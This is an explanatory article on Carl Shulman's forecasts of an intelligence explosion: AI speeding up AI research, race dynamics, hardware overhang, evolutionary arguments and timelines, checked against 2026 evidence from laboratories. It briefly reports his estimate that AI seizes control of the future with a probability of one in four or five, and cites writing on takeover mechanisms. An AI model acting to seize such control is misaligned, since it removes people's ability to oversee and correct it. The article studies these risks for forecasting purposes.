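# Carl Shulman's forecasts of an intelligence explosion and an AI-driven economy, 2008–2024

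## Who Carl Shulman is and what he forecast when

Carl Shulman is a Canadian-American researcher who has argued since 2008 that artificial intelligence (AI) able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement, and that the resulting systems would transform the physical economy. According to the online profile *Carl Shulman*, he earned a philosophy degree at Harvard, attended New York University's law school, and worked at the hedge fund Clarium Capital and the law firm Reed Smith.

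The Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published several of Shulman's early papers. He was a research fellow there and then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom led work on risks to humanity's long-term future. In early 2012 he directed careers research at 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on using their careers to do good. He has also advised Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, which is now called Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*.

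Shulman has published less on AI than his reputation would suggest. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* runs from 2006 to 2019, and most of its entries concern charity, migration, farmed animals and similar topics. It lists only one paper on AI development after 2012. Much of his thinking seems to have reached other people through conversation and unpublished notes. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as someone with a very low profile and said many earlier podcast guests had credited him with their biggest ideas. Hosts tend to introduce their guests generously, but the interview offers some support for the claim. Shulman mentioned that a report by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, which models how quickly AI could speed up AI research, grew out of Shulman's earlier work.

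Throughout this work, Shulman habitually looks for numbers. *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more* quotes at length from the second half of the same interview. There he said that when someone says research has diminishing returns, he asks how many doublings of output come from one doubling of input, and looks for data.

### The idea of an intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. It could therefore build a machine better than itself, which could in turn build a better one, and so on.

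In the abstract of a 2011 paper, Shulman and Stuart Armstrong used the term "intelligence explosion" much as Good had. They meant that programs able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would accelerate technology as they designed their successors. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, they accepted that humanity might be able to set off such an explosion but choose not to.

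By 2023 Shulman placed the start of an intelligence explosion earlier in AI's development. He told Patel that it begins once AI does enough of the work of improving AI that each improvement arrives faster than the last, even if that AI is still worse than people at many things. Human-level AI, which can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, comes later, when the process is already "deep, deep" under way. On this view, anyone checking his forecasts who waits for human-level AI before looking for an explosion would look too late.

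The process is driven by a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, and that labour produces better AI. The loop does not guarantee an explosion. If each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, progress stays steady or slows despite the extra labour.

### The 2008 debate

Shulman made his first public statement on the subject during a late 2008 debate between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. They debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

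Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. He counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also argued that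 ideas leak, so no group with a head start on farming or industry had kept the gains to itself for long, and he expected the same of AI.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart baffling. He argued that throughout history, the thing doing the improving had stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. Natural selection works by a few simple rules and has produced cats, which are vastly more complicated than those rules. Scientists build on one another's discoveries, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In an AI that could redesign itself, the thing doing the improving would improve too. He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly, but if its speed is proportional to how far it has already gone, the distance grows exponentially. He expected self-improving AI to have a threshold,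 with little happening below it and an explosion above it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how sudden the change would be and how far one project could pull ahead of the others. Their disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method, which nothing available in 2008 could settle. Hanson wanted to use concepts from the study of economic growth, which thousands of researchers had tested on other cases. Yudkowsky replied that grouping human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together already assumes most of the conclusion.

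Shulman contributed two guest posts, on 22 and 23 November. The first, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), is about brain emulation, which Hanson had been discussing. A brain emulation is software that copies the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman argued that even with this technology, one project could get far ahead of the others, because it could run copies of its own engineers. His conclusion was closer to Yudkowsky's, but he reasoned from quantities familiar to Hanson, such as wages and hardware costs. The post contains no dates or probabilities.

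### The arms-race papers

Shulman worried about a fast transition for two reasons. People would have little time to deliberate about it or supervise it, and rivals racing to be first would be tempted to give up safety for speed. The first reason appears in the abstract of Shulman (2009), *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, which compares the control of AI with the control of nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong developed the second two years later.

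They were more concerned with the speed of AI-driven research than with drones or other direct military uses of AI, where a country slightly behind can still defend itself with older weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If an intelligence explosion greatly accelerated research, a gap of even a few months could leave the follower many generations of technology behind, and perhaps unable to deter the leader. Each state would then have a strong reason to hurry, because the winner would get the benefits while the harm from an accident could fall on everyone.

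States would therefore gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong also thought an AI treaty would be harder to enforce, because bombs require rare materials and conspicuous equipment, while AI research requires only skilled people and computers. That last premise has become less accurate. By 2023 Shulman was describing training runs that might cost a hundred billion dollars and use a significant fraction of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. Inspectors would find those more easily than a room of programmers.

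The 2011 abstract also announced a game-theoretic model in which the danger depends on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development time, how much speed a competitor gains by accepting more risk, and how strongly the competitors prefer that whoever comes first builds safe AI. Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom published a model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Shulman was still concerned with coordination in the second part of his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he opposed voluntary pauses by individual AI companies and saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to the critical period.

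### The record and how to judge it

His main statements fall into three kinds. A dated forecast gives a time by which something should happen, or a period in which it is most likely. A conditional forecast describes what follows if something else happens first, and nobody can score it until that happens. A claim about a mechanism describes how a process works, regardless of when it occurs.

Besides the works already introduced, the list below includes two papers from his time at the two institutes, one with Anders Sandberg and one with Bostrom. It also includes a written discussion from September 2021, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, and an 80,000 Hours interview that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published in June 2024, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly human-level AI.

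| Year | Statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | A project that can run copies of its own engineers can set off an intelligence explosion, given enough hardware | Mechanism |
| 2009 | An intelligence explosion would leave people little time to deliberate or supervise | Conditional forecast |
| 2010 | With Sandberg: if software is what holds AI back, computing power will be waiting when it arrives | Conditional forecast |
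| 2011 | With Armstrong: a lead of months could become a lead of many technological generations | Conditional forecast |
| 2012 | With Bostrom: evolution produced intelligence, which is evidence that engineers can, with a caveat about luck | Mechanism |
| 2021 | Intelligence pays off less for animals without hands, which affects what their brains can tell us about AI | Mechanism |
| 2023 | AI that adds half or more to researchers' productivity makes later improvements arrive sooner | Mechanism |
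| 2023 | Advanced AI is unusually likely in the next ten years, compared with the rest of the century | Dated forecast |
| 2024 | If cheap human-level AI exists, the machine economy could copy itself every few months | Conditional forecast |

Only one of the nine rows has a date, and that row has no exact probability. Shulman told Patel that his expectations were "relatively concentrated" in the coming decade. Elsewhere in the interview he estimated a probability of about one half that AI would be achieved during the current expansion of spending on it, assuming it is possible at all. The decade ends in 2033, so events up to December 2026 can make the forecast look better or worse but cannot refute it. His most quotable number, the risk that AI seizes control of the future, has no year attached. He put it at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

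The 2024 interview needs different handling because nearly everything in it depends on a hypothetical. 80,000 Hours framed the conversation around AI that could do the work of top professionals on 20 watts, the power consumption of a human brain. Ordinary economic growth today does not count against what Shulman said would happen in that world, and rapid progress in AI does not by itself confirm it. A critic can still examine the steps in between, such as how quickly factories could build more factories. Wiblin and Harris published the first part on 27 June 2024, but Wiblin (2023), in *I'm interviewing Carl Shulman*, wrote on 8 December 2023 that they would record the following week, so the views may be about half a year older than the publication date suggests.

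Much of the rest consists of claims about mechanisms, which have no dates but can be checked against evidence before human-level AI exists. Researchers can measure how much effort it has taken to double the performance of chips or the efficiency of software, and whether AI tools raise the output of the people who build AI.

The earliest part of the record is the weakest. Shulman told Patel that in the 2000s he had expected human-level AI by "the middle of the century-ish". In the second half of the interview, he recalled that he "might have said 10%" for an AI takeover, partly because he hoped for 40 or 50 years in which to prepare. He was recalling these views about fifteen years later, after the deep learning boom had changed his mind. The papers from the period do little to make them more precise. Those from 2009 and 2011 refer only to this century as a whole, and attribute that timeframe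 to other writers. According to a second online profile, also titled *Carl Shulman*, the 2010 paper argued for a high probability of human-level AI before 2060. That would fit what he remembered, but a one-line paraphrase by someone else is weak evidence of what he forecast.

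## AI that speeds up AI research

### Emulated engineers

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman imagined a billion-dollar project with thousands of staff of mixed ability. Once its emulation software had improved enough that the computing time for one emulated engineer cost less than a comparable person's wages, the project would run copies of its own engineers instead of recruiting. It could have a copy learn an unfamiliar field at high speed, then duplicate that copy many times. Computing hardware, rather than the supply of experts, would then limit progress.

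He wrote this down as a small model. Let s be the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years already spent on improving emulations. Let h be the project's hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Hardware times efficiency gives the number of researchers at work, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

If e rises in proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady pace. If doubling s more than doubles e, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it less than doubles e, each takes more. Shulman did not estimate which of these holds. He emphasized hardware, writing that with too little of it self-improvement would slow to a crawl, and that ten times more would bring an immediate explosion. The equation supports only part of that, because ten times the hardware makes the same sequence of improvements happen ten times as fast, but whether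 they speed up or slow down depends on e(s) alone.

Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion". In the comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky include in their book, he pointed out that a profitable product brings a firm wealth, and that anyone with wealth can invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research. Hanson answered that an emulation working in-house costs the firm whatever it could have earned by renting it out, so the firm gets no discount by using its own. Shulman replied that only the first project would know how to make cost-effective emulations, so its research spending would buy far more per dollar than a rival's. The project would lose that advantage if it sold the technology.

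This exchange is about whether one project could pull ahead. Even if Hanson was right, the feedback loop would still work, because emulated researchers would speed up research at every firm that rented them. A more serious threat to the loop is Hanson's expectation, which Shulman had quoted in the post, that efficiency gains would quickly become hard to find after several easy orders of magnitude.

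In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argued that competition would favour groups of copied brain emulations whose members accept deletion for the group's sake. One reason he gave was that such a group could keep restarting a worker from a copy saved at peak productivity.

### The argument of 2023

By 2023 Shulman had dropped the emulations and found numbers for the missing part of the model, starting with data on chips. He told Patel about *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It covers a period when computing power per dollar rose about a millionfold while the research labour behind it rose 18-fold. Shulman had done an early version of the same analysis at MIRI about ten years before, mainly with data from Intel and other large chip makers.

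Performance rose a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over 4. Each doubling of research effort therefore yielded between four and five doublings of performance. The 18-fold rise is proof of diminishing returns, as people often say. But if AI had been doing the research, a millionfold increase in computing power would have supplied far more labour than the 18-fold increase the industry needed.

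The ratio probably overstates how much AI labour would speed up progress. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Bloom's team measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. If AI expands only the labour, each doubling of labour yields less progress. Shulman thought the ratio had fallen somewhat as chips approached physical limits.

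The next premise is that AI labour grows with computing power. If an AI can replace a worker, doubling the number of computers doubles the number of these AIs that can run. Shulman treated this as a lower bound, because a laboratory can also use extra computing power to run a larger, more capable model. It could give the hardest work to large models and the rest to many small ones.

Shulman expected software to improve first. A better chip design takes months to reach production and does nothing for chips already in use, whereas better software can run at once on every chip a company has. He also cited work by Tamay Besiroglu and collaborators suggesting that the workforce behind software advances took several years to double, while the resulting gains in effective compute doubled faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that these gains doubled in less than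 a year, based mainly on image-recognition tests.

The loop becomes important when AI contributes about as much to research as people do. Shulman contrasted this with the fax machine, which might have raised office productivity by 0.1 per cent, too little to cause explosive growth even at Xerox, which made fax machines. He looked for AI that raises researchers' productivity by 50 to 100 per cent, the equivalent of employing up to twice as many people. Software that had been doubling in efficiency every 8 months might then double in 4, and the next AI might raise productivity by 200 per cent.

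Even an AI with serious weaknesses could speed up AI research, because a laboratory can cheaply run it thousands of times on small problems and take a majority vote among the answers. The AI can also do work that no company would pay people to do, such as writing a billion programming exercises to train its successor.

### How fast the doublings would come

Shulman guessed that each doubling of software efficiency might take 25 to 35 per cent more effort than the one before. Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 8 months. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers, so the second doubling takes 8 × 1.25 ÷ 2 = 5 months at 25 per cent more effort, or 5.4 months at 35 per cent. The third takes 3.1 to 3.6 months. Because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, even an endless series of doublings would take 8 ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 21 months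 in the faster case and 25 in the slower.

The example assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that doubling the labour halves the time a given piece of work takes, that no other input runs short, and that physical limits are far away. The last assumption must eventually fail, since the sum includes infinitely many doublings. Shulman expected software gains to run out as programs approached the best the hardware allows. Still, the doubling time falls below a month after only five or six doublings, when software is 32 to 64 times as efficient as at the start.

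Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, on which Shulman advised, covers the process in more detail. Users can set their own values for the speed of software progress, the returns to additional research and how performance improves as models grow. Discussing the model with Patel, Shulman suggested that by the time AI was broadly human-level, the doubling time might have fallen from eight months to four, then two, and be heading towards one. He gave 80,000 Hours a similar forecast, starting from about a year.

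The result depends heavily on returns to research, often written r. In software, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Shulman's 25 to 35 per cent implies an r of 2.3 to 3.1. Newer estimates are lower. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table applies the arithmetic of Shulman's example to both ranges.

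| Extra effort per doubling | r | First four doublings, in months | Sum of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Shulman) | 3.1 | 8, 5.0, 3.1, 2.0 | 21 months |
| 35% (Shulman) | 2.3 | 8, 5.4, 3.6, 2.5 | 25 months |
| 44% (Ho and Whitfill, highest) | 1.9 | 8, 5.8, 4.1, 3.0 | 29 months |
| 78% (Ho and Whitfill, lowest) | 1.2 | 8, 7.1, 6.3, 5.7 | 73 months |
| 100% | 1.0 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | No finite sum |

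At the lowest central estimate, an explosion still happens, but it takes six years instead of two, and the first few doublings would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. There may also be no explosion, since the 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the third excludes a process that slows down.

The data have problems that push estimates of r in both directions. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting paper authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so some apparent progress in software may be a result of larger machines. Shulman raised this problem in 2023, when he said that some algorithms help only in very large training runs. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including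 them would raise r.

In their own example, Chan and colleagues started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, averaged the three subfields, and found that progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. Their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with their warning that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubles the speed, and r stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

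### What could hold the loop back

Shulman granted from the start that any input that research needs and AI does not supply eventually becomes the bottleneck. Computing power for experiments is the most likely candidate. Patel asked how an AI could get quick feedback on a research idea if testing it took a $10 million training run. Shulman agreed that experiments on very large models would be expensive, but expected AI to learn more from small networks and from short problems in mathematics and programming.

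Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that this reply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power in research. If it is above 1, enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, and an explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below 1, even unlimited labour produces only a limited amount of research on a fixed stock of chips. An explosion could then happen only under conditions in which a constant number of human researchers would also have produced one.

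The available data do not settle which case holds. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, as Shulman hoped, but small experiments may reveal little about which ideas work at the largest scale.

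Other work has to happen in sequence. Shulman answered that AI can run faster as well as in greater numbers. A population of AIs the size of the human research community, running 100 times as fast, could do a century of research in a year. But thinking faster doesn't remove the wait for training runs to finish. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and in Shulman's series the fourth doubling takes two and a half months at most, so software would be improving faster than a laboratory could train a new model with it. Laboratories can keep improving an existing model after training, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody has shown how much either would help.

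Partial automation can also be nearly worthless if the AI is unreliable. Shulman gave the example of a self-driving car with ten times the accident rate of a human driver, which saves the driver's wages but loses far more in insurance. Patel pointed out that this could stop the loop from starting, because AI would need to become reliable before it could help make AI reliable. Shulman replied, "this is why we're not there yet." He expected people to make AI reliable enough by continuing to scale up computing power and spending, so this part of his argument depends on a forecast about ordinary AI progress.

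Patel pressed hardest on the idea that progress at OpenAI depended on perhaps five or ten exceptional researchers like Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. He suggested that tools that helped everyone else would change little. Shulman saw "a lot of truth" in the idea of bottlenecks and accepted that some researchers contribute more than ten times the average. But he thought machine learning also depended on a lot of engineering and experiment, and that handing routine tasks to AI would free the best people for work only they could do. The stronger the bottlenecks, he said, the more of the gains would come near the end, when AI could do the whole job.

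Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds this objection into a model. Standard growth models add up researchers as if they were interchangeable, so enough first-year students would equal Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that cannot easily replace one another. AI can improve in capability, meaning the share of tasks it can do, or in efficiency, meaning how much work it gets from each unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, research eventually has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, fixed hardware has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. In the model, an explosion therefore requires returns above 1 on both.

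From recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. Shulman's 2.3 to 3.1 is comparable to the efficiency figure and straddles the top of its interval. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency has been improving, because published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot be used to answer Whitfill and Wu.

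Tadepalli's model gives some support to Shulman's view that an explosion can begin before AI does everything, because AI in the model never automates the last research task. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper in which Davidson and others reach a related conclusion for software and hardware together, that fast enough automation can in principle overcome the bottlenecks.

### Measurements from inside the laboratories

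AI now does much of the work that Patel doubted it could do. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, also cites tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what the tests could measure.

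None of these figures measures the speed of research. A company can automate most of its coding and still have to wait for experiments, or for someone to decide which experiments to run. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI carries out the whole process of building its successors.

Much of the dispute over Mythos Preview concerns how gains in staff productivity convert into faster overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that the model had raised staff productivity fourfold. It also disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the pace of overall progress would take a productivity boost about ten times larger than the company observed. Redwood guesses that overall progress doubles when staff work about five times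 as fast, and it reports that another forecasting model puts the figure at about eight times.

Shulman expected the loop to take hold when AI raised productivity by 50 to 100 per cent, but he assumed that a doubling of productivity would cut the doubling time of software from 8 months to 4. A fourfold gain would not quite halve the doubling time on Redwood's conversion, and would fall far short on Anthropic's. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

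AI progress has sped up, but the timing does not clearly show that AI's help with AI research is the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. This acceleration came well before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, and Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length.

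A later jump fits the loop's timing better. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own calculations, in which the trend up to Mythos Preview became 1.86 or 4.28 times as steep, depending on which earlier model marks the break. The result changes this much when the break moves by one model because there is so little data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model, in which case the pace could fall back.

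The doubling time of software progress has probably shortened since Shulman estimated it at 8 months. Chan and colleagues use a 2025 estimate that software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. The cost of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. These figures are based on different tests and methods from Shulman's, so the change may be smaller than it looks. They also date from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the effect of the heavy automation that laboratories reported in 2026.

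## Hardware overhang and the date of human-level AI

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

The speed of an intelligence explosion also depends on how much computing power already exists when the first capable AI appears. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined this question in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a paper for a philosophy conference in Munich. They began with an argument, which they credited to Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge, that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. According to this argument, processing power exceeding that of the human brain will be cheap within several decades, and programmers will probably produce the software for human-level AI within another two decades.

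The paper examines this argument, but the online profile *Carl Shulman* presents it as the paper's own conclusion. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) described the talk that he and Shulman had given the day before. He found continued hardware growth "pretty plausible", but wrote that critics usually attacked the step from cheap hardware to working AI, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program it. Much of the talk tested that step, and the support was weak. Better hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger jumps. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Sandberg's version of the argument also had looser dates, with 30 years for the software and an intelligence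 explosion by 2070. Neither the abstract nor his account gives a date that the two men proposed as their own.

They concluded that if hardware is holding AI back, researchers will build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine large enough to run it. That machine will be something like the world's biggest supercomputer, with little capacity left for more copies, so the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as hardware does. If software is holding AI back, hardware will keep improving well past the level that human-level AI needs. Whoever finds the right program can then use this spare capacity, called the hardware overhang, to run many copies at once or to run the program much faster. Someone optimistic about software should therefore expect an earlier and more gradual transition than someone pessimistic about it. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for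 a transition that was both late and smooth.

Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, used the same point as a reason to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI, and said most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck.

Sandberg's own explanation of why software might lag weakens the argument for a sudden start. He suggested that AI needs rare insights that adding people cannot speed up, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten. If so, 10,000 copies of an AI would not help much either. The extra hardware would have to run each AI faster instead, and the AIs would still have to wait for their experiments.

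### The overhang left by training

In 2023 Shulman expected companies to spend nearly as much as they could afford on a single training run to reach AI capable of an intelligence explosion. The 2010 reasoning implied that this would leave little spare hardware. Yet he told Patel that a run costing hundreds of billions of dollars would use enough computing power for tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds.

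Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. A model trains on much more material than a person encounters in a lifetime, and its developer wants training finished in months. Shulman spoke of AIs with a million years of education. To fit a million years of experience into four months, a cluster must process it about three million times as fast as a person would. When training ends, the same cluster can run at least three million copies at human speed.

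The calculation can also start from the number of operations. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a cluster performs 10^27 operations in a training run of 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months. Its speed is 10^27 ÷ 10^7 = 10^20 operations a second. If one copy of the finished model needs 10^15 operations a second, the cluster can run 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 copies as soon as training is over.

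At $25,000 per chip, $100 billion buys 4 million chips. A leading chip of 2023 performed very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and with one mind per chip, that makes 4 million minds. Shulman's figure of hundreds of millions of minds therefore requires bigger budgets or software that needs less computation per mind, and he assumed some of each. He expected these minds to be smaller than human scale because their long training would let a smaller model do the same work.

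In the 2010 paper, spare hardware builds up across the world while programmers search for the right software, whereas in the 2023 account the developer buys it to train the AI. Shulman did not make this comparison himself, but on this reading of the two texts, human-level AI can come early and still set off a sudden explosion, which the 2010 argument did not allow for.

Recent estimates support the claim about the number of AIs, with caveats about what they count. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist. This figure is an upper bound that covers hardware worldwide and assumes the agents run on cheap models, which fall far short of human-scale minds.

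### Evidence from evolution

Shulman's oldest evidence about when AI might arrive comes from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, through variation and selection. A brute-force search is therefore enough to find intelligence, and engineers who know what they are looking for should be able to do better.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) examined a serious objection to this. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them. Because of this effect, which philosophers call an observation selection effect, we seem unable to infer from our own existence how lucky evolution had to be.

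The strength of the objection depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom tried two leading approaches. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. Far more such observers would exist if intelligence evolved easily, so the objection almost disappears. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some readers would object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology with hardly any biological evidence.

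Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so that fact alone is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Abilities that evolved outside the human line are evidence, because our existence did not require them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use separately, as have crows and elephants.

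The timing of evolution provides a second line of evidence. In one model, intelligence required several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. On the rare planets that complete them all, the steps tend to be spread out, with a similar interval between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth probably has about a billion habitable years left, which suggests that there were not many hard steps. With seven, only 21 per cent of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. The model also implies that at most one hard step has happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

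Neither line of evidence rules out the possibility that human intelligence depended on luck much earlier in evolution. Nervous systems evolved only once, and humans, octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited theirs from the same ancestor. Octopus and crow brains may also work in ways that would not scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily become good at anything else. Shulman and Bostrom therefore judged that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives perhaps moderate support to the evolutionary argument.

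By 2023 Shulman was less troubled by the selection effect. He told Patel that it was not very important, because engineers can skip an improbable event such as the origin of cells or brains. This argument is convincing for cells but less so for brains, since engineers still have to reproduce whatever made early nervous systems work.

Patel asked whether a hard step might lie between an octopus and a human. In reply, Shulman cited Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist who finds how many neurons each species has by dissolving brains and counting the cell nuclei. She describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. It is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and humans have a longer childhood in which to use it. Shulman compared this to training a larger AI model for longer.

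Shulman argued that other animals did not scale up as humans did because a long childhood is usually too dangerous. An animal with an even chance of dying every three months has only about one chance in a thousand of surviving for 30 months, so it would rarely live to use what it had learned. Language and technology made learning more useful to humans, and their larger size and longer lives gave them time for it. AI developers face no such penalty, because twice as much training costs roughly twice as much money.

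The primate evidence concerns only the step from ape to human, so it helps little in judging how hard it is to build something as capable as an ape. Applying it to AI also relies on an analogy between brains and neural networks. Shulman found the analogy persuasive partly because AI had followed the same pattern, with larger models repeatedly overcoming weaknesses that critics had called fundamental, such as losing old skills while learning new ones.

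### From mid-century to the next ten years

Evolution suggests that human-level AI is possible, but not when it will arrive. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the nervous systems from a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16, and another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but it is unclear whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

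Shulman told Patel that in the 2000s he had spread his probability fairly evenly across each tenfold increase in the computation that AI might need, from about 10^25 to 10^35 operations. He reasoned that AI needing less would have to be implausibly more efficient than animals, while a higher requirement would mean that engineers were doing hardly better than blind evolution. He also lowered the odds for the next five or ten years because nothing then looked close to human-level AI. He expected AI around mid-century, and thought that if the algorithms proved absurdly hard to invent, researchers could eventually learn them from the brain. Deep learning progressed without needing much help from neuroscience.

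With the probability spread this way, the date depends on how fast developers move through the tenfold steps. Shulman cited Epoch AI data showing that the computation used to train AI systems had grown by more than 20 such steps since 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010, so the pace since then had been about four times as fast. He expected the current build-up to cover about half of the remaining steps in ten years or so, and so put about half of his probability in that period.

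His other figures lead to a similar result. Raising the budget for a training run from $100 million to $100 billion buys 1,000 times as much computation. If chips double in efficiency every two years, they add a factor of 32 over a decade, for a total increase of 32,000 times, or about 4.5 tenfold steps. If the largest runs of 2023 used near 10^25 operations, the bottom of his range, then spreading the probability evenly over ten such steps puts 45 per cent of it in the following decade.

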